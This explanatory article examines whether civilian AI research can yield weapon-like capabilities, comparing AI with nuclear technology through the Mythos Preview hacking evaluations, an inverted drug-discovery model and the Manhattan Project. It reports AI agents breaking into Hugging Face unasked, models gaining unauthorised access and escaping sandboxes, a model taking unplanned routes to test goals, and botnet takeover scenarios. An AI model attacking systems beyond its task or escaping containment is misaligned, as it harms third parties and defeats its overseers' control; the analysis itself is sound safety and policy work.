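# Unintended weapons from AI research and the comparison with nuclear weapons

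## The claim, and why it is compared with nuclear weapons

Most research on artificial intelligence (AI) has civilian aims. Companies and universities build systems that write software, answer questions and help scientists. Some researchers, company heads and officials warn that this work could produce something as harmful as a weapon of mass destruction without anyone involved wanting a weapon. An *unintended weapon capability* is a power to cause mass harm that a system or finding has without its makers intending it.

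The people who give this warning tend to compare AI with nuclear technology. By 2023 Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Chatham House, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, 2023). When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb, Hassabis recommended an international institution and pointed to the IAEA (Horowitz and Kahn, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, 2025). In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for controls like those on nuclear arms in an interview (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). The day before, US President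 Donald Trump had called warnings about AI "hoaxes". That same week a candidate to lead the UN sided with Bengio (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

The claim, in its strongest form, is that a company with no interest in weapons can come to own the equivalent of one, learn of it late and then lose it easily. The argument does not assume that the developers or the model are malicious. Developers train AI models to be good at things in general, and the abilities that make a model useful, such as finding faults in software or reasoning about chemistry, are largely the abilities an attacker needs. Developers cannot list in advance everything a training run will produce, so they find out by testing the finished model. Because the model is a file, it is easy to copy.

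### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which start out random. To train a language model, a program gives it a stretch of text without the next word, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. If the true word received probability *p*, the program records an error of −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process over trillions of words of text. Afterwards, developers usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check.

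The error in that first stage is a single number that doesn't separate chemistry from cookery, so a change that helps the model predict a pharmacology textbook probably also helps it with poisons. This is why abilities tend to arrive together. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the major AI companies, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at those companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Developers intended the gain in coding, but what else came with it is an open question.

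*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of weights times the number of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion words of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take thousands of specialised chips weeks to perform. The finished weights, at two bytes each, fill 200 gigabytes and fit on a pocket drive. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a model whose weights anyone may download is an *open-weight model*. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are *frontier models*.

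### Three senses of "unintentional"

Arguments about accidental weapons often slide between situations that have little in common.

A result may be unforeseen, meaning that nobody involved expected it. AI can produce such results more easily than most engineering can, because developers choose the training procedure and not the individual weights. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, counts the resulting opacity among AI's main risks.

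A result may also be foreseen but not intended. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the example of a system that helps chemists make new drug compounds but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Because this risk has been published, anyone building such a system today can know about it beforehand. A builder who goes ahead in order to develop drugs accepts that risk, and not intending the harm does little to excuse it.

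Another category is things made for testing or defence that later do harm. A well-known example in biology is gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study the danger. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar standards for an AI system that could carry out a massive cyberattack. A security team might train a model to break into networks in order to learn how to protect them. The makers in these cases intend to create the dangerous ability, but not for it to be used against anyone. Calling these cases unintentional stretches the word, but people who warn of accidental weapons do count them, and the harm is the same.

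Real events do not always fall cleanly under one of these. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating a large group of AI agents (programs that take actions on their own), the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked for the attack. The immediate lesson in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity practice. OpenAI presumably did not expect the attack, but Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, pointed out that researchers had long warned of the combination of a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Whether a result counts as unforeseen therefore depends on whose expectations are considered, since it can surprise the team running a test even when others in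 the field have long worried about it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If nobody foresees an ability, a promise not to build weapons doesn't help, and developers can only guard against the ability by looking for it. When developers foresee the danger, the argument is about whether the benefit justifies it and who gets to decide. Something dangerous made on purpose for a test mainly needs to be securely contained.

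### What the weapon would be

"Weapon", like "unintentional", is ambiguous. It can mean the model itself, a file that gives whoever holds it the means to attack, or something the model produces, such as a recipe for a toxin, a working attack on a widely used program, or a mathematical method for breaking a cipher. Once somebody has written down what the model produced, it can be used without the model, so locking the model away doesn't prevent its use.

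Some weapon designs are much closer to causing harm than others. VCDNP's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026) explains that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally required physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. AI can supply some of the expertise, but even a perfect bomb design is harmless without fissile material such as plutonium. An attack on software needs a computer and a network connection, so a finding can be used to cause damage without manufacturing anything. The claim about accidental weapons is therefore most plausible for software and least plausible for nuclear bombs, with biology and chemistry in between, even though people usually illustrate it with a mushroom cloud.

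The remaining possibility is a system that does the harm itself, with no human attacker. The UN panel calls this loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts on its own and people can no longer count on being able to steer it, hold it back or shut it down. The main example is the Hugging Face break-in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could, within six to twelve months of his writing, be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in is good evidence that agents will attack targets nobody gave them, but it isn't evidence of how fast their power to do damage will grow. For that, readers have only the forecast of Amodei, who has access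 to unreleased models but also a financial interest in selling them.

Misuse of a model by an attacker and loss of control over an AI system call for different precautions. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that misuse depends on the protections a developer installs and how the developer tests them. Loss of control, he argues, depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well people can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster. If he is right, some unintended harms can be prevented.

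### Fission and the IAEA

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks in two and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In a power reactor, the operators hold *k* at 1 to produce heat steadily. In a bomb, *k* is well above 1. If it were 2, the number of fissions would double each round and reach 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after eighty rounds. That is roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium, and eighty rounds take less than a millionth of a second. Because the same physics can power a city or destroy it, fission is the standard example of a *dual-use* technology, one usable for both peaceful and harmful ends.

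Nuclear bombs are rare more because their ingredients are hard to obtain than because the physics is difficult. *Fissile material* is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a bomb-maker has to raise that share (enrichment) or breed plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel (reprocessing). Of the seven steps in producing nuclear material, starting with mining, enrichment and reprocessing are the most sensitive for the spread of weapons, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023).

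The IAEA, an intergovernmental agency founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. It grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its inspectors also check that nuclear material states have placed under its supervision stays in peaceful use.

The builders of the atomic bomb knew they were building a bomb, so accidental origins cannot be the whole reason for the comparison. Makrehchi bases it on consequences rather than physics, because both technologies are dual-use and a failure with either may be catastrophic and irreversible. He says the main difference is that fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, while a model spreads easily once its weights are available.

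### What scholars take from the nuclear case

Scholars have written a good deal about how useful the comparison is. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear case to draw lessons for AI. She searched two large databases of scholarly journals, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or their governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

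Hatz sorts the 43 into four problem areas, and the "nuclear case" turns out to be a different thing in each.

- Studies of a technology's early years go back to the time between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, and to the failed plans for international control that followed. They ask what scientists and governments can do before a dangerous technology fully exists.
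- Work on international security borrows from the Cold War. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", where each power could wreck the other's bid for AI dominance. Another study models a technology race and finds that spending on safety can raise the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
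- Writers on institutions and treaties look above all to the IAEA as a model, and most of them stress its limits at the same time.
- The newest group is about regulation at home, and its nuclear case is the power station. One idea it takes over is that developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed beforehand. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

The similarities these authors list between AI and nuclear technology are the power to transform societies, dual use, an origin in scientific breakthroughs, strategic importance and the scale of the possible harm, but not whether a weapon was intended. Writers in this literature compare the two mainly because both are dangerous and useful, and much less because either produced a weapon by surprise. The differences the authors list are that AI is software, that it develops quickly, that private companies lead where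 states once did, that compliance is hard to check, and that there is no agreement about the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful despite all this, because much of its use does not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being similar. It provides developed concepts, such as deterrence and stability, and applying them to AI shows where they stop fitting. It also provides warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the 1946 American plan for international control. The Soviets saw that plan as an attempt to make US dominance permanent, and an AI plan that locks in one country's lead is likely to be rejected for the same reason. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. The comparison also widens the range of options people are willing to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered handing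 all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. Hatz acknowledges the method's weakness, which is that there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

Critics make a strong case that the differences between the two technologies make the comparison misleading. Klyman and Piliero accept that both depend on scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for one and advanced chips for the other, but they see no other important similarities. A country can run reactors without making bomb material, but no separate "mode" distinguishes a helpful AI model from a harmful one. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, but little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and removing its protections is cheap. Private firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Chatham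 House says the nuclear model of governance "would not work at all well" for AI. Other critics worry about how the comparison affects people's thinking. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford, says it risks reviving the all-or-nothing reasoning that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than any international framework.

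The two camps agree on most of the facts and list nearly the same differences, but the critics overstate one of them. Klyman and Piliero describe enrichment to bomb grade and the reprocessing of plutonium as having no peaceful purpose. However, some countries reprocess spent fuel to make more fuel, and the centrifuges that produce the lightly enriched uranium used in most power reactors can also enrich it to bomb grade. Inspectors therefore have to keep checking that civilian nuclear programs aren't being used to make weapons.

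Hatz has a good answer to anyone who thinks dissimilar cases teach nothing. Her answer to the Stanford worry is weaker, because her evidence shows how scholars use the analogy, not how it affects ministers or voters who hear it. Her selection also biases the result, because a critic who dismissed the comparison without working through a nuclear case would not be among the 43. Still, the critics' own proposals lend her some support. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share AI safety technology, and they cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a cryptographic lock on nuclear weapons that the United States shared with the Soviet Union.

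## How AI research with other aims can produce a weapon

Lessons from nuclear policy matter for AI only if civilian research can produce something like a weapon. This can happen in at least three ways. A model trained for ordinary work may turn out to be good at attack, someone may take a tool built to avoid harm and use it to cause harm, or a system may do damage while its makers are still testing it. Each has a documented case, though how much was unintended is debatable in all three.

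### General skill that carries over into attack

Some mistakes in a program let an outsider do things its owner would never allow. An attacker has to find such a flaw and then write working code that takes advantage of it, called an *exploit*. A defender has to find flaws in order to repair them, and often writes exploits too, to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Much of this is ordinary programming. The programmer reads code closely, works out what it will do with input its author never expected, and tests it.

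Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the clearest example so far of programming skill carrying over into hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws.

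Anthropic's researchers compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox web browser and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. The researchers also ran both models once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades, a little over twice as many, and reached grade 5, which Opus 4.6 never did, on ten fully patched targets.

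A dangerous ability can appear this abruptly even if the underlying skill grows smoothly, because a complete exploit needs many steps in a row to go right. If an attack takes twenty steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it about once in 87 tries (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115). At 95% per step, it succeeds more than one time in three. Real attacks don't divide into equal and independent steps, but the example shows why a developer who sees moderate progress in coding may be surprised by a large jump in hacking ability.

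Anthropic then looked for *zero-days*, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. They make a good test because the model can't be repeating something from its training text. When users directed it to, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found it, along with several dozen other findings, in a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning. This result matters most for the comparison with weapons because it means that anyone with access to the model can use its skill.

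Outsiders could check only a small part of this at the time. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. They instead published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from the withheld documents, which let anyone confirm later that the documents existed in April and haven't changed since. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's flaw reports by hand and agreed with its severity grade in 89% of them. Anthropic paid the reviewers, but a wrong grade would be easy to expose once the flaws became public.

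Anthropic decided against a general release. Under *Project Glasswing*, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before models of similar ability became common. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) predicted that such models would be widely available within six to twelve months. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) notes reports of unauthorised access to the model within days. The US government also tested the model, and a US official cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) said it found flaws in classified systems.

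### Outside tests of Mythos Preview

A company that calls its own product dangerous is also advertising it, so independent measurements matter more than usual here. The British government's AI Security Institute published the first substantial ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of its tests are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

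Puzzles of this kind test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of actions across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that focuses on the systems that run industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack machinery.

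The simulations were easier than the real world. The institute told the model to attack and gave it initial access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

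The AI Security Institute later received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer copy completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The first result is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good copies would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time by luck alone. The second is stronger evidence, because no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

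The institute also tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but nobody can say by how much because the test was too easy for them. Only six tasks in the test take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

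By June, the research group Epoch AI had enough public evidence to combine about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored about the same. Epoch AI found that they were partly right, because several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Many of the older tests were also so nearly solved that they could no longer show which of two good models was better.

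Newer and harder tests did distinguish between the models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built one such test from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41. No other model did so even once in the same set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the test's builders verified the transcripts.

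The evidence is much less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw that someone has already pointed out is presumably easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no sign that it was more advanced than the earlier tools.

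Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, but said the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. This is partly because a model that can write an exploit can use it to test whether a suspected flaw is real. Exploit-writing is the ability that worries people most, but it is awkward to remove because it also makes the model's reports reliable enough for defenders to use.

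### Whether Anthropic trained for it

Anthropic says the hacking skill was a by-product. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts this. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious, deliberate training on security tasks, with rewards for success at attack and defence. He has no inside information and calls his view highly speculative. The model improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things. In his experience, a sharp improvement in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill, while making a model larger improves everything a little. Hacking also suits training by reward, because it is much easier to judge whether an attack worked than to devise one. And Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking for years as a safety measure, so it may already have had most of the exercises needed for such training.

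The pattern of scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because small gains in reliability at each step can produce an enormous gain at a task with many steps, as in the arithmetic above, and the largest gains were in complete exploits. GPT-5.5, a second company's model that ran ahead of the trend, is equally consistent with general progress across the industry and with two companies having had the same idea. In Anthropic's favour, Carlini and colleagues work there and can find out what went into the training, while Millidge is guessing from outside.

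A company could, however, truthfully say that it had not "explicitly" trained a model to write exploits if it had trained it to find and repair security flaws. Such training might teach the model most of the skills it needs to write exploits. Anthropic could narrow the dispute by publishing how much of its model's training consisted of security tasks of any kind.

If hacking skill comes along with programming skill, a company that wants a model to be better at programming has to plan for it to be better at hacking too. If Millidge is right, the developer chose to give the model this ability and could have left it out. But he concludes that the scarce ingredient would then be a collection of training exercises, which other developers can put together without a giant model or vast amounts of compute. He expected open-weight models to reach similar ability within about a year, and he praised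 Project Glasswing for using the time before then to repair critical systems.

The ability was foreseen on either account. The AI Security Institute had been tracking hacking skill in AI models since 2023, and Anthropic regularly ran its own tests. A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently" far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which suggests it expected that to change. At most, the company was surprised by the speed of the change. If Anthropic's account is right, the hacking skill was foreseen but not intended. If Millidge's is right, Anthropic created the skill on purpose, and only its use against victims was unintended. Mythos Preview would then belong with dangerous things made for testing or defence, and "unintended weapon capability" would be the wrong name for what it can do.

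### A harmless objective reversed

Drug-discovery software has to predict which molecules are poisonous so that it can avoid them. A typical program proposes new molecules, estimates their effects and penalises the ones that look toxic.

The best-known demonstration comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company. The organisers of a Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons control asked the company to talk about how its field could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us", the researchers wrote afterwards, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare for the talk, they changed one of their programs to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. The program listed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that it predicted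 to be even more toxic. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that this took under six hours. The researchers made none of the molecules.

The researchers made the reversal deliberately, to warn people, and knew what they were asking the program for. The unintended part was the dual-use tool. Its builders had developed it to help patients and had never thought of it as a danger, though the organisers who invited them evidently had some idea that it could be one. The researchers produced the list of molecules on purpose as a demonstration, so it belongs with gain-of-function research, and it would do harm only if someone else obtained and used it.

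Retellings of the exercise tend to leave out that nobody synthesised or tested the new molecules. In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, a US senator compares the exercise with the Manhattan Project and writes that the model designed "40,000 potential weapons in six hours". That rate, nearly two a second, measures how fast a computer can list candidates, not how many would work. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) are more careful in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, saying that the exercise demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a tool but did not demonstrate that the new molecules are toxic.

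It is also unclear how much a longer list of poisons would help an attacker. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the prospect an "unreasonable spectre" because the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway partly supports him, since the cult Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, an agent that had been known for decades. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* treats the cult as the classic example of a group with moderate resources, better equipped than lay people but far less so than a state. Such a group's main difficulty is making and delivering a substance, and a list of new poisons doesn't remove it. The researchers' best reply is their warning that many companies will synthesise compounds to order and that few checks would stop anyone from ordering a new and extremely toxic one. A new poison could therefore help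 an attacker avoid notice even if it were no deadlier than existing ones.

The researchers published the exercise in a scientific journal and briefed the White House science office on it, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Their recommendations included setting up a hotline for reporting misuse and sharing models through an online service, so that the developer keeps control over how others use them.

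### Biological design tools

Biology has similar AI tools. Some predict what a gene or protein will do, and others propose new genes or proteins. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used such tools to predict which variants of the virus would escape people's immunity. These predictions help in planning vaccines, but they could also interest someone who wants to cause harm.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published, experimentally confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen. In the nearest result, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes based on a known bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria), and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. A virus capable of causing a pandemic would need several further traits at once, and Chan and colleagues argue that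 risk assessments should concentrate on those traits.

The developers of Evo 2 foresaw the danger and left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training the model further, although the result was modest. Evo 2's developers would have foreseen any harmful use of the model without intending it, whereas the drug company in 2022 had not thought about misuse.

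Few developers take even that much care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites a finding that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The last two percentages appear to come from a study that Chan and colleagues also describe, which examined 57 leading tools in detail. If so, they amount to 13 risky tools, eight of them open source. Eight freely available tools are enough to worry about, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to all 1,107 tools the study identified.

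Turning a design into an organism still takes laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, though it helped them get somewhat further with the intermediate steps. Another study found that on tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Together the studies suggest that AI at present removes the difficulty of reading, planning and analysis. One group of researchers thinks that even this conclusion underrates the danger, because they believe the importance of hands-on skill has been exaggerated.

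Automation might change this. Teran reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Experts told her, however, that such laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher does. But she adds that biological vulnerabilities are drastically harder to patch than software, and that the human immune system has no equivalent of Project Glasswing, so people could do less if an accidental weapon appeared.

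### Harm during a test

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself risky. To learn whether a model can attack a network, testers have to ask it to attack one, give it tools and time, and switch off the protections that would make it refuse. They prevent harm by running the test in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with no route to real systems. If the isolation has a gap, the model can attack real systems while the testers still believe the attack is simulated.

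The Hugging Face break-in was a case of AI research with other aims producing a weapon. OpenAI attributed it to one of its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of unauthorised access by Anthropic's own models, so bad luck at one company is a poor explanation.

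Cases like these fit best among dangerous things made for testing or defence that later do harm. The testers deliberately set the model up to carry out attacks, but they did not foresee that it would attack a real company. Even in a well-contained test, a model may reach its goal in a way that nobody planned. Cheng and colleagues describe a test in which Mythos Preview had to break into programs using a particular flaw. It got in 226 times, but in 69 of those it used a different flaw from the one the testers had in mind. Inside the sandbox this only complicated the scoring, but the same behaviour is dangerous when an unplanned route leads out of the sandbox.

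A model can become better at attack without becoming more inclined to leave the sandbox. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that by Anthropic's measurements the version released in November 2026 was better at finding flaws and less inclined to escape in controlled tests. This encouraging result suggests that developers can train against the tendency to escape without giving up the skill. But a model that is better at finding flaws can also do more damage when it escapes, and if the damage per escape grows faster than the escape rate falls, the lower rate is not an improvement.

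## What was unintended in the making of the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a weapon that came out of research with other aims. In 1932 physicists were studying the atomic nucleus out of curiosity, and in 1945 the United States exploded a bomb based on what they had learned. Surviving letters, patents and reports show when people first saw that such a weapon was possible and when they decided to build one.

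### From the neutron to Trinity

James Chadwick, a physicist at Cambridge, discovered the neutron in 1932. This particle, found in atomic nuclei, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it and it is an excellent probe for studying them. Ernest Rutherford, who ran the laboratory, had predicted such a particle in 1920, but neither man foresaw that it would be a step towards a weapon.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, foresaw the nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew how to produce one. On 12 September 1933 he read in a newspaper that Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that this annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. He patented the idea and later assigned the patent to the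 British Admiralty to keep it secret, so he clearly had weapons in mind. But he didn't know which element would work, and his experiments failed to find one.

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934. They believed they were making new elements heavier than uranium, but they were actually splitting uranium nuclei. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. For more than four years, physicists in several countries produced fission and misread the results. This unrecognized fission is the closest parallel in nuclear history to an AI model with an ability its developers haven't noticed.

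In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two, and how much energy this released. None of the four had been looking for fission, so the discovery that made the bomb possible was unforeseen, even though Leo Szilard had described five years earlier how such a discovery could be used.

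Other physicists saw the implications almost at once. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had measured that fission releases more than one neutron on average, so a chain reaction looked possible. Szilard urged his colleagues not to publish, and that summer he and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, rather than the tonnes others had supposed. For about three years, many people foresaw the weapon while governments were still deciding whether to try to build it.

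From 1942, when the United States set up the Manhattan Project, every major step was deliberate. Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago that December, and the project exploded the first bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first, but, as Bostrom points out, they carried on after Germany had been defeated.

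### The industrial project

In 1939 physicists knew that a bomb might be possible, but nobody had the material for one. Producing it took most of the Manhattan Project's money and people. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States had spent $1.89 billion on the project by the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. That is close to what the country spent on small arms during the war, excluding ammunition.

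| Part of the project | Cost to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $237 million | 13% |

The Manhattan Project spent about 21 dollars at the two sites that made fissile material for every dollar it spent at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer and his colleagues designed the bombs. The workforce was split similarly. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in the middle of 1944, with a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos and its related sites. Turnover was high, so the total number of workers was far higher than the peak. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people, about one American in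 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. His estimate assumes a steady monthly turnover of 17% and counts rehired workers twice, but the project would still have been very large with half as many people.

Making the material was also the slow part. Hanford sent its first plutonium to Los Alamos in February 1945, and the Trinity test followed five months later. In 1944 the designers had to give up their first plan for a plutonium bomb, but they had time to find another while the plants were still being built. By the end of the war the project had made four bombs. It exploded one at Trinity and two over Japan, and never used the fourth.

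Most of the people who did this work did not know what it was for. Wellerstein mentions construction workers who died in ordinary site accidents without learning that they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The labourers did not foresee the weapon, but the people in charge had intended it from the start. A project can therefore be deliberate even if nearly everyone in it is unaware of its purpose. The bomb could not have been built without someone deciding to make it, because it required enrichment plants on a scale that nobody builds by accident.

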